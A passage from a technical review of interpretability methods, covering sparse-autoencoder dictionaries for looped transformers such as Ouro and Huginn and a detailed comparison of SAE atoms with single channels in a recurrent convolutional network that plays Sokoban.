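The most striking edits used directions from this formula rather than atoms from the dictionary. Writing such a direction into three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength, made a chosen token appear in all 300 continuations, up from a third. This worked for tokens the model had originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th, but never for tokens ranked much lower, and it had no effect in Mamba-2. The experiment shows that a person can steer the model through its memory, but it provides little evidence about whether the SAE found the right atoms.

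In one experiment, Young steered the 4B model by strengthening atoms that were more active at sentence boundaries, and the number of line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. Strengthening random atoms even more strongly raised the number slightly. The effect was therefore specific to the sentence-boundary atoms, but their label gave no clear reason to expect fewer line breaks rather than more. A similar attempt with atoms for proper nouns changed nothing.

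### Transformers that loop

A looped transformer ties its weights across depth by applying the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. *Looped Transformers* (2026) writes this as

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)

where hᵣ is the activation vector after r rounds. Each round refines the model's work on the same text instead of reading a new token.

Two open models represent the main designs. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of layers. The larger version runs 48 layers four times, for a total depth of 192. Huginn has two ordinary layers at each end and repeats only the four in the middle, so 16 rounds give a depth of 68. It also feeds the processed input back in at every round. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice.

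As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an SAE, transcoder or crosscoder trained on a looped transformer. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) notes that researchers have extended feature-level circuit tracing to image generators that run in steps, but not to loops with tied weights. Researchers have instead studied looped models with linear probes, analyses of activation geometry, and lenses that translate activations into words.

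*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether one dictionary could work for every round. Its lens estimates how a small change in each layer affects a later layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. The lens also gives each vocabulary token a direction that researchers can add or remove. Unlike an SAE, it cannot discover features that don't correspond to a single token.

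In Huginn, lenses fitted to different rounds were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9991 when compared at matching distances from their targets. A direction therefore has much the same effect in every round, which is a good reason to try one dictionary for all rounds. The four repeated layers may still need separate dictionaries. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers in a loop settle at different fixed points, and *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tracked Huginn's activations block by block and found that the results from two lenses depended on the block.

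Sharing a dictionary across rounds is less straightforward for Ouro. Wang and Reid gave it a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, and found the concept "Italy" in both the second and third rounds. But they found no trace of it when they used the lens to carry the second round's activations into the third. Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every round, so its activations there take a form suited to prediction, and the next round has to build its concepts again. A shared dictionary might still work, because the same layer could rebuild "Italy" along the same direction each time. Researchers could check by training an SAE on one layer in one round and testing it on that layer in the others.

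Rounds with tied weights can still do different work. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examined small looped models that follow a path through a graph. In one of them, some rounds advanced several steps and others hardly moved. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) tested a version of Huginn's design in which each token uses only some of the weights, and found that the selection changed between rounds. A shared dictionary might therefore have atoms that are active only in certain rounds.

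The training data would also need to be chosen carefully. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) reports that Huginn's activations converge, with each round changing them less than the last. Sampling all rounds equally would therefore give an SAE many near-copies of the final activations and relatively few examples from the early rounds, where most of the change happens.

Loops also make it harder to test an atom by deleting it. In Ouro, each round tends to rebuild what an edit removed, so Wang and Reid had to repeat the edit in every remaining round. In Huginn, edits had an effect only within about two rounds, because the model keeps recomputing its content from the input. Deleting an atom once could therefore make an important feature look useless. Adding an atom can also mislead. Huginn could put concepts it had computed itself into words 98% of the time, but in 97 attempts it never did so for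 concepts the researchers had inserted.

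## A recurrent convolutional network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. One network that plays it is both convolutional and recurrent. Without using a dictionary, researchers have worked out part of how this network chooses its moves, so they can check a dictionary's atoms against what they already know.

### The game and the network

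The player can push a box but not pull it, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level has four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. The network earns points for placing boxes and finishing the level, and loses a little with every step.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design. The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, which are gated recurrent layers that keep a separate activation vector for every square of the board. Each vector has 32 channels, and each update uses a window of 3 by 3 squares. Before every move, the network runs all three layers three times. Each of these rounds is called a tick, and the state carries over between ticks and between moves. The network learns from rewards alone and has no separate model for simulating moves.

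Each layer updates its state in two steps:

c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h ← o ⊙ tanh(c)

Here h is the part of the state that other layers and later ticks receive, c is an internal memory, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each of the gates f, i, j and o is a sum of convolutions followed by a function that bounds each channel's value separately.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, while a non-spatial LSTM solved 74%. When Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start, the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, but a non-spatial LSTM did not improve. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and noticed that it sometimes walked in circles before touching a box. Holding the player still for the first six steps removed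 about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that the network walks in circles to gain time for planning.

Researchers can also read a plan from the network's activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on another copy of the network to predict, for each square, which direction the player would next push a box off it. A probe given one square's vector did almost as well as one given the vectors for 3 by 3 squares. A single square is therefore a reasonable unit to decompose for this information, which is one of the five premises for using an SAE. Adding the probes' vectors to the third layer made the player push a box along a longer route in 81% of trials, compared with 4% for random vectors of similar length.

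### Atoms compared with channels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on h, one square at a time. The dictionaries had 512 to 2,048 atoms, 16 to 64 times the size of the 32-number input, and used 4 to 16 atoms at once. For each layer, the team chose an SAE that explained more than 90% of the variance and had atoms they could interpret from maps of the coefficients.

They then compared atoms from the last layer, with eight active at a time, to single channels on seven concepts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

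| Concept | Channel | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Target square | 98 | 98 |
| Unsolved target or box | 93 | 91 |
| Target with a box on it | 93 | 92 |
| Next move is up | 92 | 84 |
| Next move is down | 89 | 88 |
| Next move is left | 85 | 76 |
| Next move is right | 92 | 86 |

Every interpretable atom they identified already existed as a channel. For the four moves, the atoms scored 5.9 points lower than the channels on average, and the gap was largest for left (76.2 against 85.1). Linear probes trained on all 32 channels did about as well as the single channels, so combining channels added little for these moves.

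The atoms mostly missed cases instead of giving false alarms. When the atom for left was active, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the channel, but it detected only 63% of left moves, while the channel detected 85%. TopK may be partly responsible, since it keeps only the eight largest activations, and the atom for left could match the vector well without being among them. Feature absorption could have the same effect if other atoms took over some of the left moves.

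A single channel represents both solved and unsolved targets, with positive values for unsolved targets and negative values for solved ones. The SAE had a separate atom for each, which makes labelling slightly easier, but the channel's sign already distinguished them.

### How the network extends a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels of the same network by hand. In 20 of them, a strong activation on a square means the player will push a box from there in a particular direction. Another 10 channels do the same for the player's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. The team calls these 59 "path channels". Of the rest, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

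The convolution kernels that connect path channels build the plan. Suppose a box stands on the first of five squares in a row and the target is on the fifth. The player has to push the box right from each of the first four squares. The network starts the plan near the box and the target, so an idealised "box right" channel has the values

(1, 0, 0, 1, 0)

A plan extension kernel copies an activation to the next square. One kernel works forwards from the box and another works backwards from the target. After one pass, the two parts meet:

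(1, 1, 1, 1, 0)

Negative contributions from the encoder (the layers that first process the board) and from channels that mark targets stop the forward kernel from also activating the fifth square, which would push the box past the target. A longer gap takes more passes, because a 3 by 3 kernel moves information only one square at a time. Similar path channels in several layers speed this up, so a plan can grow by several squares per move.

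Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight. When a route hits a wall, the wall produces a negative activation, which the extension kernels carry back along the route until another route can replace it. When two routes compete for the same square, the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one, much as overlapping atoms compete in the LCA.

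Several interventions support this account. In one, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 58%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

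They also edited channels to make the player take a different action. This worked in 86% of cases for the box channels and 53% for the player channels. The corresponding probes from 2024 had succeeded in 82.5% and 21% of cases, respectively. The advantage over the probes is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the player's movements.

To test how the network prunes failed routes, the team made negative activations positive. In the channels for pushes more than about ten steps ahead, this stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85% of cases. In the channels for earlier pushes, it worked in only 49%, perhaps because negative values there also help settle competition between routes. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the kernels between "box down" and "box right" left both routes active.

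The evidence for the extension kernels comes mainly from their weights. Averaged over many channels, the kernels show the expected pattern in this network and in four others trained from different seeds, but most of the individual kernels depart from it. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. However, this strengthened many kernels at once, and strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well. A more specific test would be to delete only the forward kernels and check whether plans still grow backwards from the targets.

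### What a dictionary of single squares leaves out

In the five-square example, a dictionary could describe the finished plan perfectly, with one "box right" atom active on each of the first four squares. But its codes would not show that the second square's activation came from the box and the third's from the target, or why the plan stopped at the fifth. Comparing the codes from successive ticks would show the plan growing, but not what rule extends it.

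Wider atoms would help only partly. A convolutional dictionary could represent a straight stretch of a route with one coefficient, and atoms that extend over time, like those in Olshausen's video model, could represent a route growing to the right. But how a route grows depends on walls, boxes and competing routes, so the dictionary would need many atoms for different cases of one rule.

Researchers could recover the rule by combining the atoms with the network's weights. For each offset in the 3 by 3 window, the weights from h to a gate form a 32 by 32 matrix K. If dᵢ and dⱼ are two atoms, the number

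dⱼᵀ K dᵢ

measures how strongly dᵢ on one square drives the gate in the direction dⱼ on the neighbouring square. For two single channels, this is just one entry of K, which made the path channels' connections easy to examine. The result covers only the input to a gate, and a researcher would still need to account for the multiplications that follow.

Some of the network's preferences may not correspond to any atom. For example, it usually takes the shorter of two routes, but it may have no feature for route length. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes needed two more squares, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore seems to favour the route that will connect first, which is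 normally the shorter one.

Treating each grid position as one square of the board also causes a problem. Many channels are displaced, some by two squares, so the 32 numbers at one position can describe several different squares. An atom that combines "box down" and "box right" might therefore refer to pushes from two different places. The 2024 comparison allowed for displacements when scoring targets, but the SAE still received the unaligned vectors. Shifting each channel back into place before training would fix this.

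Recurrence makes deletion tests harder, as in looped transformers. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped steering the player along a poor route, the network usually worked out a better one. It could likewise rebuild a deleted part of a plan from the squares around it, so researchers may need to delete an atom at every tick.

The order of events is easier to represent. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the earlier push in a short-term channel and the later one in a long-term channel. After the first push, it moves the second into the short-term channel. An SAE could have separate atoms for the earlier and later pushes, whereas the GRU's onion code represents order only through the size of the coefficients.

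Even with good probes, it can be harder to find how a network computes than to find which concepts it represents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it planned. On average, the teams recovered 76% of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues, but they did not discover that the network plans both forward and backward.

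### Why the channels did so well

One possible explanation is that this network has little superposition. It has about five channels for each direction in which a box can move, and a network with too few channels for its features might not have room for these copies. But the copies help plans spread faster, so they could be worthwhile even in such a network. The 29 combined channels and 21 unlabelled ones could also contain features in superposition. Researchers could retrain the network with 8 or 16 channels per layer and see whether atoms begin to outperform channels.

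The gates act on each channel separately, so they may also encourage features to line up with channels, as ReLU does in image classifiers. Pooling adds to this pressure. The network takes the maximum of each channel over the whole board and sends it to every square, so a channel that mixed two moves would also mix them in its maximum. But some channels in image classifiers respond to unrelated things, so this pressure does not guarantee that each channel represents a single feature.

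The encoder offers a comparison within the same network. Its output also has 32 channels, but the encoder contains no nonlinear functions, so its output has no preferred axes. If atoms beat channels there but not in h, the gates would be a likely reason. But the encoder represents simpler information, so the comparison would have to use concepts present in both, such as target locations.

Neither explanation accounts for the atoms' lower scores. If the features already lie along channels, a good SAE should learn those directions and score as well as the channels do, since a dictionary of at least 512 atoms has room for 32 directions and their opposites. The lower scores on the four moves therefore suggest a problem with the SAE's training, objective or encoder. To find out which, researchers could first measure the cosine between the atom for left and the corresponding channel. A high cosine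 would suggest that the direction is right and the encoder misses cases. If the cosine is low, they could build a dictionary of 64 atoms by hand, one for each channel and sign, and search for the best codes with eight active atoms. If this dictionary reconstructed the state better than the trained one did with the same search, the problem would be in training. If it did worse, the objective would favour other directions.

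The choice of concepts also favoured channels. Four of the seven concerned the player's next move, and the 2025 analysis shows that the corresponding channels hold the chosen move on every square for the final layers to use. The comparison left out the routes of boxes, which are central to the plan, and did not examine what the combined and unlabelled channels contain. The "target" channel represents targets less exclusively than its score of 98 suggests, because it also responds weakly, with the opposite sign, to squares that boxes will cross. An SAE could separate these two signals without improving its score for targets.

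Most plausibly, single channels already describe the next move and the targets well, and the SAE recovered the moves imperfectly. It is still unclear whether the 50 combined and unlabelled channels are also good descriptions. A fairer comparison would use the 2025 labels for box routes and select additional atoms at random, including ones hard to interpret.

It should also measure effects on behaviour. The 2024 probe for the player's movements had an F1 score of 72, but editing the state with it produced the intended change in only 7% of cases on average. Researchers could instead edit an atom and a channel with the same label, keep each edit in place for several ticks, and compare how often the plan and the player's moves change as expected from the label.
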